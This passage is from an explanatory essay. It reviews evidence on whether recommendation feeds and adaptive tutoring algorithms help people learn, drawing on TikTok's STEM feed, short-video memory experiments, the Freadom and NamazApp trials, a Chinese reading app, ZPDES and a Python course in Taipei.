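TikTok also has a separate STEM feed for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. According to MediaPost's *TikTok Doubles Down On Educational In-Feed Content*, it opened in March 2023. TikTok first turned it on by default only for users under 18, and later did the same for adults in the United States, Britain and Ireland. TikTok (2024) reported that 25% of teenagers worldwide visited it each week. TikTok's *Bringing #STEMTok to Life on National STEM Day* (2025) reported one in three for American teenagers.

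These are the company's own counts of visits, and they don't show that anyone learned anything. A visit to a feed that is already on the screen may last only a few seconds. TikTok says it works with Common Sense Networks and the Poynter Institute to check that the videos are accurate and suitable for the viewer's age. Such checks would help with a wrong explanation of resonance, but they wouldn't change the order in which Ruth sees the right ones.

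The STEM feed also partly solves the problem of not knowing which word to search for. Ruth only needs to know that she is interested in science or engineering, and the feed may then show her a video about resonance. But she has to choose to open it, much as she would have to start a very broad search. Someone who enjoys bridges but thinks of science as a school subject may never open it, and would have to come across resonance in the main feed.

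### What experiments have measured

No study appears to have randomly varied which videos an open video feed recommends and then tested what viewers learned. Similar experiments exist for learning apps, including the one in *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (2025), but those apps' users came to learn and their designers had already decided what to teach.

The nearest experiment on an open platform concerns politics. In spring 2024, Meta stopped recommending political posts on Instagram from accounts that users didn't already follow. *Effects of Political Content Recommendations on Instagram* reports an experiment that randomly assigned users to turn these recommendations back on and measured their political knowledge in follow-up surveys. The same design would suit science videos, which would better test the argument about missing words, because most adults can name a political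 topic they want to learn about.

Other experiments show that people can learn from content delivered to them in an app. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications on. Those assigned to news accounts ended up knowing more about the news than those assigned to other accounts. In *Effects of Infotainment Features in Instagram News Stories on Knowledge*, Wirz (2026) gave 350 people a knowledge test after a week. The groups that had followed a news account made for the experiment did better than the control group, whichever version of the account they saw. In both experiments the researchers chose the accounts, a choice that an algorithm would have to make in a recommendation feed.

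Experiments that compare short clips with longer material are less encouraging. *Brain scans shed light on how short videos impair memory* (Petrova, 2026) describes one in which the psychologist Meiting Wei and colleagues in China randomly divided 57 students into two groups. One group watched a continuous ten-minute video about a little-known tourist destination, and the other watched seven short clips with the same information and number of words. In a test straight afterwards, the students who watched the continuous video answered about 66% of the questions correctly, and those who watched the clips answered 43%.

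In *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos*, Petrova (2026) describes two larger experiments by the same team. The 180 students in the first thought they were taking a break and didn't expect a test, while the 185 in the second knew one was coming. The students who watched clips scored lower in both experiments. In the second, they had also forgotten a larger share of what they learned by the next day, so trying harder did not make up for the format.

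The Chinese experiments imitate the rhythm of a feed but not its recommendations. Everyone in the short-video group saw clips the researchers had prepared from travel footage, padded with shots such as silent aerial views, and nobody could swipe. A continuous travel film also has a storyline that makes its facts easier to remember, which is lost when the film is cut into clips. The short format does less harm to a clip that explains one idea from start to finish, as a good one on resonance would.

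TU Braunschweig, a German university, reports a similar result with text. About 120 people aged 18 to 30 learned the same material from either two short videos or a written version, and those who read it did better on a quiz. Some participants had first watched three minutes of entertaining clips.

Short videos did worse than a text or a longer video with the same content, but better than no extra lessons, which suggests that the comparison matters more than the format. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Bite-Sized Learning for Statistics via TikTok*, business students who got extra lessons on TikTok scored significantly higher than classmates who didn't. Because the lessons were added to the course, part of the gain may reflect more time spent on statistics.

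A student who would otherwise read the chapter on resonance would probably learn less from the clips than from the chapter. But Ruth was never going to read it. Without the resonance video she would have watched another bridge video, so she gains even if it teaches her only a little.

A platform could test this fairly easily. It could take people who watch bridge videos but have never searched for resonance, and show half of them a few videos on it. A week later, it could ask everyone the footbridge question and count how many in each group had since searched for the term. If 5% of the control group and 7% of the group shown the videos answered correctly, about 2,200 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Platforms routinely run much larger tests, on hundreds of thousands of people.

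### Other ways to get the missing word

A feed is only one source of unfamiliar words. A syllabus is largely a list of topics that beginners could not have named, ordered by someone who knows which ones depend on which. A physics teacher would teach Ruth the prerequisites before resonance and then set her problems.

Chatbots weaken the argument further, because a learner can use them without knowing the right word. Ruth can ask why a bridge would sway more and more as people walk across it, and a chatbot will give her the term, explain it and offer practice questions. Belkin and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 1982, in which people would describe their problem instead of specifying the information they needed, and the system would respond over several exchanges. *Investigating the Anomalous States of Knowledge Hypothesis in a Real-Life Problem Situation* (2005) describes an older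 theory in which people reword their questions because they think a librarian or a search system won't process them otherwise. Chatbots make much of that rewording unnecessary.

The argument still holds only for people who have not noticed a gap in their knowledge. Ruth isn't taking a physics course, and she can't ask a chatbot about swaying bridges if it has never occurred to her that they sway. A feed has an advantage here, though a chatbot that suggested topics unprompted would share it. The advantage is also smaller than the phrase "topics you could not have searched for" implies, because it covers only the first encounter with a topic.

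### Videos that feel instructive

A feed that rewards watching will favour videos that make people feel they have learned something, whether or not they have. The dissertation *How Do We Know What We Know?* cites research in which using social media raised people's sense of how much they knew, independently of any gain in knowledge. Studies that rely on learners' own reports have the same problem. *The Reel Deal* (2025), which evaluated short educational videos made with a language model, asked people whether the videos had helped them understand the topic and remember key points. Positive answers to those questions are weaker evidence of learning than correct answers in a quiz.

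For example, popular accounts of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in the wind in 1940, often present its collapse as a case of resonance. Engineers mostly attribute the collapse to flutter, in which a structure's own movement draws energy from a steady wind. Ruth could watch all of a spectacular clip that gives the wrong explanation, rate it five stars and feel well informed.

YouTube measures viewers' satisfaction as well as their watch time. It asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings others would give. Goodrow acknowledges that satisfaction isn't enough for factual subjects, because people may be very satisfied with a video saying that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the reliability of news and information, and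 uses their judgements to train a system that assesses other videos. This guards against gross falsehoods, but probably not against a slightly wrong account of a bridge collapse.

Curiosity has a similar weakness as a goal. Loewenstein noted that satisfying it tends to disappoint people. A title that hides the key fact can therefore earn a click even if the video has little to offer, and a system that rewards clicks will learn to show more such titles. People also avoid some gaps in their knowledge. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the desire to answer a question as one motive for seeking information, and the wish to think about pleasant things and ignore unpleasant ones as another. A learner who has just got a problem wrong may prefer a video that doesn't remind them of it.

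Holding a viewer's attention still helps them learn. *Attentional state, not trait, predicts test performance in video-based learning* measured how similarly viewers' brain activity rose and fell during short educational videos, a sign of how closely they were paying attention. This similarity predicted their scores on an immediate memory test better than their school grades or working memory did. A feed is therefore useful when it finds a video on resonance that Ruth will pay attention to, but it needs a separate check on whether the video is accurate and whether she understood it.

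### When a feed interrupts study

A student who opens a video app to look up one term will also find a stream of other videos, and two experiments suggest that this stream can affect what the student does afterwards. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, 72 university students watched short videos, a documentary or nothing. Those who had watched short videos were worse at using a cue to prepare for a change of task. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and each group had only 24 students. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* reports that students were worse at remembering to carry out a planned action after watching short videos for 40 minutes. The study tested no shorter period, so it doesn't show whether five minutes would do any harm.

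A student who watches a clip about resonance risks staying on the app too long, though neither study suggests that a single clip harms anyone's homework. In the survey by Faverio and colleagues, 28% of teenagers on TikTok said they spent too much time there, compared with 19% on Instagram and 19% on Snapchat. Searching for the term and then closing the app avoids most of this risk, but only students who already know the term can do that, and they don't need the feed to supply it.

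## Learning apps that tested recommendations

Learning apps can test their users, so they are a good place to check whether getting people to use an app more also helps them learn more. Researchers have run large experiments on an English-reading app in India, a children's reading app in China and an app that teaches Muslim prayer, but only the prayer app experiment measured what users knew.

### Stories matched to children's tastes

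Freadom, made by the Indian firm Stones2Milestones, offers short illustrated stories to children learning to read English. It had about 55,000 students a month during the research described in *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (2023). Reading a story and answering the optional questions usually takes ten minutes at most. Editors used to choose the stories for each school grade, so every child in a grade saw the same ones.

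Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, describe how they replaced the editors' picks in one section of the app with recommendations based on similar users, a method known as collaborative filtering. The system learned from a score for each time a child came across a story:

- 1 if the child finished the story
- 0.5 if the child started it but did not finish
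- 0.3 if the child only looked at its description
- 0 if the child passed over it and opened another story

The model gives each child and each story a short list of numbers, chosen to fit past scores as closely as possible. Suppose there are two numbers, which roughly represent humour and animals, and Meera's are 0.9 and 0.1. A funny story with 0.8 and 0.2 matches her at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a serious story about elephants with 0.1 and 0.9 matches her at 0.18. The model then adjusts for how much Meera usually reads and how popular each story is. On past data, its average squared error was 0.096, only 6% lower than the 0.102 for a version without the personal match.

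The editors had unintentionally given the team unusually good training data. They showed everyone in a grade the same stories, so no feedback loop had yet shaped the records.

Once a week, the system ranked the stories for each child and put the top 15 in a section called Recommended Story. It removed each story once the child started it. If a child used the section for two days without finishing any of the top three, the system dropped those three as well. The system did not explore deliberately, but this rule kept three poor recommendations from blocking the stories below them.

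### A 60% rise from a low base

In July and August 2021, the team randomly assigned 7,750 students to the personalised section or the editors' picks for two weeks. The rest of the app stayed the same for both groups. The table gives averages for the students who opened the app at least once during the trial.

| Average per student over two weeks | Editors' picks | Personalised section | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
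| Total score in the section | 0.28 | 0.45 | +60% |
| Total score in the whole app | 3.79 | 4.32 | +14% |
| Stories finished in the whole app | 1.89 | 2.25 | +19% |
| Estimated reading time in the whole app | 12.65 minutes | 15.15 minutes | +20% |

The 60% rise is statistically solid, but use was very low to begin with. Only 3,023 of the 7,750 students opened the app during the trial, and 525 of those looked at a story in the section. Across the whole app, the personalised group read for about two and a half minutes more in two weeks. The team estimated this by adding up the expected reading times of the stories that children finished.

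The 14% rise is less certain. Its margin of error runs from roughly zero to 28%, and only about a third of the extra use came from the section that had changed. Good recommendations there may have encouraged children to read elsewhere in the app, but part of the difference could be chance.

Children in the personalised group also did not get further through the average story they came across. They simply read more stories per visit.

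Children with unusual tastes gained most. The team called a child a niche reader if more than half of the stories they had read before the trial were outside the most popular quarter. Niche readers' section score rose by 0.33, while the other children's rose by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Heavy users gained more than light users, but only if they were also niche readers. This makes sense, since editors choose stories for the typical child and already serve that child well.

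Children needed at least 60 recorded interactions with stories to take part in the trial, because the model predicts poorly with fewer, and only about 15% of Freadom's users had that many. The results therefore don't show what personalisation would do for a beginner.

### Running out of good matches

After the trial, the company gave the personalised section to every eligible student, and Agrawal and colleagues followed the effects for five months. They no longer had a random control group, so they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below the eligibility threshold. If the cut-off is 60 interactions, as it was in the trial, a student with 61 is much like a student with 59, but only the first gets personalised stories. A difference in their later reading is then probably due to the recommendations.

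For students who began receiving personalised stories during this period, the effect was about 2.5 times as large as in the trial. Programmes usually become less effective as they expand, but Agrawal and colleagues suggest that for algorithms, the benefit measured in a trial may be a lower limit.

Another explanation is that the two estimates describe children at different stages. The students in the trial had already finished an average of about 55 stories, and many had probably read the ones that suited them best. A child who has just reached the threshold has more good stories left. The team's other main result supports this explanation, since the gains came mostly in a student's first weeks and then shrank as the predicted quality of the remaining matches fell sharply. The larger effect may therefore come more from good timing than from expansion.

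Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of stories limits personalisation more than the algorithm does. YouTube has billions of videos and will hardly ever run out of ones to recommend to a viewer, but an app with a few hundred stories will. Freadom's method also can't recommend a new story until enough children have read it, so adding stories would help only if the app did some item exploration, as Google did with its reserved places.

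Collaborative filtering doesn't always raise use. *Data-Driven Interaction Review of an Ed-Tech Application* (2018) evaluated recommendations in a library of apps for children aged 2 to 10 and concluded that its version of the method did not seem to add value. Apps on the left of the row got more clicks.

### What Freadom's score leaves out

The Freadom trial did not measure learning, and the follow-up's main results are also about engagement. The team acknowledged this limit after the trial. Learning was hard to measure accurately and slow to appear, so the system offered the stories a child was most likely to finish, which may not be the ones that teach the most.

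The scoring rule could easily favour stories that are too simple. If Meera would finish an easy story nine times out of ten and stop partway the other time, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A harder story with ten new words, which she would finish half the time and stop partway the other half, has an expected score of 0.75. The system would put the easy story first, although she might learn more from reading half of the harder one.

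### More sessions and less mastery in a prayer app

NamazApp teaches beginners how to perform Muslim prayer. For the trial in *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, the app's developers had to write down, for the first time, what they wanted people to learn. They divided the goal "pray correctly" into smaller ones, such as how to perform ablution, the ritual washing before prayer, and what makes an ablution invalid. A language model then proposed which exercises and quizzes tested each goal, and the developers checked and corrected its list.

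The team randomly assigned 5,751 learners to three groups for two weeks. One group followed a fixed sequence of lessons that the developers arranged. Another got recommendations from collaborative filtering, as in Freadom. The last group got lessons that the app's records marked as contributing to the app's learning goals.

| Method | Learners | Sessions per learner | Share of recommendations clicked | Mastery score |
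|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert sequence | 1,963 | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.464 |
| Suggestions from similar users | 1,856 | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.390 |
| Suggestions tied to learning goals | 1,932 | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.421 |

People returned 9% more often with suggestions based on similar users than with the fixed sequence, but their mastery was 16% lower. The share of recommendations clicked, a standard measure of a recommender's quality, was almost the same for all three methods, so developers judging by clicks would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

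The mastery score adds up a learner's best result for each goal, from any exercise or quiz that tests it. Suppose Yusuf scores 0.6 on the ablution exercise and 0.9 on a quiz about the obligatory steps, but never opens the quiz about what invalidates ablution. He gets 0.9 for the first goal and 0 for the second, so his total is 0.9. The team chose this rule to be generous, since one good result is enough.

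If each goal is worth at most one point, even the best average in the table, 0.464, is less than half a goal. Over the two weeks, either most learners got no further than the first few quizzes, or many took none.

The score also depends on which quizzes a learner takes. Someone who studies every article on ablution but skips the quizzes gets 0. A fixed sequence designed by teachers probably leads everyone to a quiz after each lesson, while a system that bases its suggestions on similar users may offer several popular articles in a row. Some of the fixed sequence's lead could therefore come from more testing instead of more learning. This problem may be worst for the suggestions tied to learning goals, because that method chose lessons that contribute to a goal, while the score counts only items that test one. Giving everyone the same short quiz at the end of the two weeks would have shown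 whether the fixed sequence led to more learning.

The team did not test learners beforehand either, so the scores include what people already knew when they installed the app. This matters less for comparing the methods, because random assignment should have spread experienced learners evenly across the groups, but it means 0.464 does not measure how much the app taught.

The team published no significance tests or margins of error, and said a larger and longer experiment might establish significant differences. With groups of this size, the gap in mastery between the fixed sequence and suggestions from similar users would pass the usual significance test if the standard deviation were below about 1.2. That threshold is two and a half times the highest average, so the gap is probably more than chance, unless a few users had very high totals. The gap between the fixed sequence and suggestions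 tied to learning goals would need a standard deviation below about 0.7, which is less certain.

Suggestions tied to learning goals did better than their place in the table implies. Mastery divided by sessions was 0.084 for that method, 0.082 for the fixed sequence and 0.063 for suggestions based on similar users. This comparison is crude, and the team's plot of the first ten sessions shows mastery rising fastest with the fixed sequence. Still, the ratios suggest that the goal-based method fell behind mainly because people came back less often.

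The subject may also have favoured the fixed sequence. NamazApp's users are all beginners learning the same skill, and they have to learn ablution before they can pray correctly, so an expert can put the lessons in one good order for everybody. Freadom's stories do not depend on one another, so a fixed order is less useful there.

### Free books on a Chinese reading app

Neither app tested what happens when children choose for themselves from a large collection. Cao, Pan and colleagues studied this in *How Effective Is Subsidizing Access to Broader Digital Educational Content*, using data from a Chinese reading app for schoolchildren. The company gave children a free membership that opened a broad library of e-books and audiobooks, without changing its recommendations.

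The company gave out the memberships in stages between September 2019 and April 2020 to children who had recently been active. Cao and colleagues compared the change in each group's reading with the change over the same days among children who had not yet received the membership. The company did not assign memberships at random, but the two groups' reading had followed similar trends beforehand. Chinese schools closed for part of this period because of Covid-19, so the effect may be a different size in an ordinary school year.

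Daily reading time immediately rose by 428%, or about 4.7 extra minutes a day over the first week. The percentage is so large because the children had been reading very little on the app. The increase then shrank, most of all in poorer cities. The table shows the extra minutes of reading per child per day, with cities split into three groups by the size of their economies.

| Cities | School-related reading, first 7 days | School-related reading, first 60 days | Other reading, first 7 days | Other reading, first 60 days |
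|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 4.48 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Middle third | 4.25 | 2.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Richest third | 4.17 | 2.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Children in the poorest cities gained the most from free access in the first week but the least over two months, when their extra reading about science was too small to distinguish from zero.

Cao and colleagues found that children in poorer cities were worse at choosing material of the right difficulty and less able to keep up long reading sessions. In the poorest cities, each minute of reading in the first week was associated with about 3.0 minutes of later reading if the material suited the child, but only about 2.2 if it was too easy or too hard. Material that was too easy was at least as harmful as material that was too hard. In the richest cities, the figures were about 2.8 and 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

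These figures don't establish the team's conclusion that unsuitable material does more harm to poorer children. The estimates are so imprecise that the gap between the poorest and richest cities could be chance. Nobody assigned the material at random, either, and a child who picks books carelessly may be less interested in reading to begin with.

Cao and colleagues think the contrast between rich and poor cities comes from how much parents help. It was larger at weekends and on holidays, when parents are more likely to be at home. They also checked whether poorer children were sharing a phone with their parents, which would make them read later in the day. But children in all three groups of cities read at similar hours, mostly after 8 p.m.

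A recommender system that aimed at a child's reading level could do some of the work of a parent who picks the right book. Other studies add to the evidence that level matters. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social programmes, reports in *Isolating the effects of personalization in a targeted instruction program in India* that lower-performing pupils learned 0.22 standard deviations more maths in nine months when the software's material matched their level. In *A Library in the Palm of Your Hand*, Margaryan, Peter and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen 11- and 12-year-olds from low-income German households e-readers with a library limited to books suitable for their age. The children read significantly more, and the researchers credit the extra reading with further improvements.

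Free access and personalised recommendations also seem to help different children. On the Chinese app, children who had not read in the week before they got the membership gained about 4.0 minutes a day over two months, compared with 3.2 for the others. Freadom's recommendations helped heavy readers most and weren't available to children with short histories.

### Engagement as a stand-in for learning

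The Chinese study did not test the children's reading either. Cao and colleagues link reading time to education by showing that most of the extra reading related to the school curriculum. Some children therefore probably learned something, but a child can spend that time on a book that is far too easy.

The Freadom team suggests that designers could find a surrogate, a quick measure that tracks learning closely enough to be used in its place. For a surrogate to work, a change to the recommendations that raises it must also raise learning. It isn't enough that people who use an app more also learn more, because keen learners will do both whatever the app recommends.

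Sessions did not meet this condition in NamazApp. Suggestions from similar users ranked first by sessions but last by mastery, so a designer choosing by sessions would have picked the method with the lowest mastery score. Suggestions tied to learning goals ranked last by sessions, and the fixed sequence ranked first by mastery. Despite its flaws, this is the only one of the three tests that could have revealed such a conflict.

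*The Impact of Comprehension-Focused Digital Reading on National Literacy Outcomes* found that, in a national reading programme in Seychelles, accuracy on the programme's quizzes was the strongest predictor of pupils' growth on national English exams, while the amount they used the programme showed little association with it. This is a reason for caution about using engagement as a surrogate for learning, even in reading apps, where it may work better because the time spent is itself practice. The researchers linked the programme and exam records afterwards, so the result doesn't prove that understanding more stories caused the growth. Pupils who were improving quickly for other reasons would also have answered more questions correctly.

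Freadom already asks comprehension questions after each story, so it could measure more than completion. But comparing raw quiz scores between groups would not work, because children who get different stories also get different questions, and many skip the questions. Rewarding the system for correct answers would favor the easiest stories, so designers who reward learning directly have to account for how hard each question is.

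A fair comparison of Freadom's two groups would require giving all the children the same reading test before and after. Two weeks would be too short, because two and a half extra minutes of reading would not measurably improve anyone's English. The five months of the follow-up might have been long enough. Such tests are feasible outside the laboratory. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects of a Video Recommendation System for Algebra* (Leite, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which recommending videos to students in large online courses raised their achievement as well as their viewing.

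## Algorithms that choose a learner's next exercise

If Freadom rewarded correct answers, it would favour the easiest stories. Designers can avoid this problem by rewarding improvement, so that an exercise a pupil always gets right or always gets wrong earns no reward.

A viewer may like cooking videos for years, so a feed can keep showing them, but an exercise is useful only until the pupil has mastered it, and each good recommendation brings that moment closer. The basic bandit model assumes that an option's average reward stays the same, which isn't true of exercises, so a teaching algorithm has to give recent results more weight and keep checking its other options.

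### Learning progress

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the tasks that a child can't yet do alone but can do with help the "zone of proximal development". Designers of teaching software use the term more loosely, for exercises that are neither too easy nor too hard. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (2024) describes the hope that such exercises will keep students motivated by challenging them without frustrating them.

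A teacher can often find the right level by talking to the child, but software may have little more than right and wrong answers to judge by. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Lopes and colleagues, 2013) therefore describes a bandit algorithm that favors exercises on which a pupil is currently improving. The algorithm, ZPDES (Zone of Proximal Development and Empirical Success), uses this improvement, called learning progress, as its reward.

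The algorithm takes a pupil's most recent answers on one type of exercise and splits them into an earlier and a later half:

progress = share correct in the later half − share correct in the earlier half

The table uses eight answers for each of three exercise types.

| Exercise type | Earlier four answers | Latest four answers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 correct | 4 correct | 0 |
| B | 1 correct | 3 correct | 0.5 |
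| C | 0 correct | 0 correct | 0 |

The algorithm favours B. A system that rewarded correct answers would choose A, which the pupil has already mastered.

ZPDES usually picks exercises in proportion to the learner's recent progress on them, but it still explores by making a small share of its choices at random, much like epsilon-greedy. If that share is 20% and the learner has recently progressed only on B, ZPDES picks B about 87% of the time, and A and C about 7% each.

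Progress measured from eight answers is also noisy. A pupil whose chance of a correct answer stays at one half will show progress of 0.5 or more about one time in seven by luck. ZPDES reduces this problem by blending each new result with the exercise's earlier score.

The formula has two further weaknesses. A pupil who slips from four correct answers to one gets a progress score of −0.75, so the algorithm becomes less likely to choose the exercise just when a teacher would go back to it. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits* builds on a later version that adds a model of forgetting. The formula also doesn't measure understanding that has not yet produced a correct answer. *Guiding Curiosity* (2026), a study of young children playing with new toys, separates progress in performance from progress in information. A pupil who has worked out why an answer was wrong, but hasn't yet got one right,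 has made progress only in information.

### Opening and closing exercises

Trying exercises at random would waste a pupil's time and might discourage them with sudden jumps in difficulty. Clement and colleagues therefore ask a teaching expert to map which exercises depend on others. The algorithm chooses only among the exercises open to that pupil.

When a pupil's success rate on an exercise passes a set level and the next one up is bringing clearly more progress, the algorithm closes the easier exercise and opens a harder one. If an exercise brings no progress, the algorithm can open a different kind, such as one that gives prices in speech instead of writing, and close the harder exercise for a while. *Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) describes a variant whose map links skills instead of exercises. There, progress unlocks new skills, and the algorithm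 drops an exercise once the pupil succeeds at it too often.

### A money game in French schools

Clement and colleagues tested ZPDES with 400 children aged 7 and 8 in 11 schools around Bordeaux. The children practised splitting numbers into tens, units and cents by playing a game in which they paid for objects or gave change. The team divided each class into four groups. One didn't use the game, another followed a sequence that an expert had designed and tested in earlier studies, and a third used ZPDES.

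The last group used RiARiT, which needs more information. It estimates a pupil's level in each of seven skills on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares the estimate with the level that an exercise requires. If the estimate is 0.5 and the pupil solves an exercise that requires 0.7, the reward is 0.2 and the estimate rises. Someone has to specify beforehand the level that every exercise requires in each skill.

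Pupils had 40 minutes to play. The table shows the average difficulty level they reached in each type of exercise.

| Type of exercise | Expert sequence | RiARiT | ZPDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one object | 5.42 | 4.47 | 2.79 |
| Giving change for one object | 1.66 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| Buying two objects | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| Giving change for two objects | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

Clement and colleagues conclude that ZPDES did better than the expert sequence in most cases. ZPDES pupils got further in the three later exercise types, but the difference was clear only for the last type. It was borderline for buying two objects and not significant for giving change for one. At the hardest level of buying one object, 75% of pupils on the expert sequence succeeded and none of the ZPDES pupils did. ZPDES moved children on to new types sooner, and children can't succeed at an exercise they never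 see. The levels pupils reached therefore partly reflect which exercises each method offered, as the mastery score did in the NamazApp trial.

The team also gave written tests a few days before and after the game. These would have allowed a fairer comparison, but the team reports the results only for all the players together, compared with the non-players. About 65% of the players who started at level 1 in buying one object moved up, while about 15% of the non-players who started at the two lowest levels did. The tests show that the game taught children something, but not that either algorithm taught more than the expert.

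The team's simulations suggest that adapting the order of exercises helps more when pupils differ in which exercises they can use. When all 1,000 simulated pupils could learn from every exercise, ZPDES did about as well as the expert sequence. When some pupils could not use certain exercises, as a child who can't yet read could not use written prices, both algorithms beat the expert sequence. RiARiT did best in simulation, but ZPDES did best in the classroom by the team's measure. Because of this difference, the team warns against assuming that the same settings describe every child.

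*Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that compared learning more directly, in 265 children aged 7 and 8. Those who used ZPDES learned more and had a better experience than those who followed a curriculum designed by hand. Some children could also make choices unrelated to difficulty, which increased motivation and learning with ZPDES but not with the fixed curriculum.

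### Rewarding an estimate of skill

An algorithm can also use a statistical model to estimate what a pupil knows, and treat a rise in that estimate as its reward. *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (De Kerpel, Thuy and Benoit, February 2026) does this with a form of Thompson sampling that takes into account facts about the learner, including past results, a state mathematics score and estimates of boredom and frustration. For each exercise, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible link between these facts and the expected gain.

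The reward comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a model in which a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and each answer changes the estimated chance that they know it. In an invented example, that chance is 50%. A pupil who knows the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, one who doesn't guesses correctly 20% of the time, and each exercise teaches the skill to 10% of the pupils who lack it.

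| Answer | How often | Estimate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 84% | +0.34 |
| Wrong | 45% | 20% | −0.30 |

The average change is 0.05, which is the true amount of learning in this example, since half the pupils lacked the skill and a tenth of those acquired it. The estimate rises by 0.34 after a correct answer mostly because the answer is evidence that the pupil already knew the skill. Over many pupils, the drops after wrong answers offset this effect, but only if the wrong answers stay in the data.

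De Kerpel and colleagues kept only records in which the estimate rose, to focus on exercises that had helped learners progress and to save computing time. In the example, this filter would raise the average gain from 0.05 to 0.34.

The researchers tested four methods on records from 2004 to 2006 from ASSISTments, an American mathematics tutoring site. Filtering left 167,585 records from 1,250 pupils.

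| Method | Average estimated skill gain |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with facts about the learner | 0.198 |
| Thompson sampling without them | 0.172 |
| Suggestions based on similar exercises | 0.170 |
| Suggestions based on similar learners | 0.164 |

Facts about the learner seem to help, since they account for a 15% improvement over plain Thompson sampling. But the filter makes it hard to tell whether the best method found exercises that teach more or exercises on which a correct answer raises the estimate more. No pupil used any of the four methods, and old records can't show how pupils would have responded to different recommendations.

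Past data can lead researchers to overestimate the benefit of a new order of exercises. Researchers who reviewed this field in 2019 had built their own fractions tutor and used records from earlier pupils to look for a better order of problems. Most of their models predicted that the new order would add at least one point on a 16-point test. In a trial with 220 pupils, those given the new order averaged 7.97 and those given the old one averaged 8.12. The new order began with the problems that earlier pupils had finished fastest, but those pupils had usually practised on many others first, and beginners took much longer over them.

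### Where these methods have beaten other orders

The same review gathered 41 experiments that compared an order found by reinforcement learning or a similar method with another order. The algorithm beat every alternative in 21 of them. There was no significant difference in ten, and the alternative did better in only one. Most of the others had mixed results or helped only the weaker students.

Success depended heavily on what the algorithm was ordering. It worked in 11 of 14 experiments with separate facts, such as foreign words and their translations. Learning one word barely affects learning another, and psychologists have good models of how people forget, so an algorithm can work out when a word is due for review. It also did fairly well at choosing between types of activity, such as solving a problem or studying a worked solution. Four of ten experiments found a benefit for students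 in general, and another four found one for weaker students.

The algorithms did worst when the topics depended on one another, as they do in most school subjects. None of the experiments on such topics found a clear advantage for the algorithms over all the alternatives. According to the review, this is because researchers have no general theory of how to order these topics, and a student's knowledge becomes too complicated to estimate from ordinary amounts of data.

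Weak comparisons explain some of the successes. Of the experiments that found a benefit, 71% compared the algorithm only with random order or with other algorithms that had no record of working well, versus 35% of those that found none. The algorithms also did worse in classrooms than in laboratories. Only three of 15 classroom experiments found a significant advantage for students in general, and four more found one for weaker students.

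### A Python course in Taipei

A newer classroom trial used a stronger comparison. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python programming course that students at ten Taipei high schools took in the first half of 2025. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to hold back answers until a student had made a real effort. The team gave a randomly chosen half of the students practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, as many courses do. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

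Beginners rarely write a working program on the first attempt, so a model that tracked only whether first answers were right would show no learning. The team used a language model to estimate how many serious attempts each student needed, ignoring minor changes such as fixes to spacing and typos. The language model also rated whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just for the answer.

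The algorithm uses this evidence to estimate a student's starting level, how fast they learn and the highest level they could reach. It keeps many possible combinations of these three numbers and gives more weight to the ones that fit the student's latest work. Before each problem, it simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems and assigns the first problem from the one with the best predicted final performance. After the student solves that problem, it plans again.

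Students took the final exam on paper, without devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues say this could be equal to six to nine months of schooling, based on gains of 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year in countries such as the United States and Finland. That conversion is rough, because a year of school may raise scores on a beginners' programming exam by much more or less.

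| Students | Gain from the adaptive order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 |
| Students with some Python skill | 0.008 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 |

The pattern for beginners fits the 2019 review, in which algorithms tended to help students who were new to the material. But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could explain both gaps in the table.

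The sample also limits the result. The team analysed 770 of the 1,047 participating students, excluding dropouts and suspected cheaters, among others. Dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups. The Hechinger Report points out that all the students were volunteers, and the course offered a government-backed certificate that they could use in university applications. Less motivated students might respond differently.

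Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent more time on them and made more attempts. Statistically, the extra time accounts for almost all of the gain. Engagement and learning rose together in Taipei, where the extra time went into problems that an algorithm had picked for their effect on learning. In NamazApp, by contrast, the method with the most sessions had the lowest mastery.

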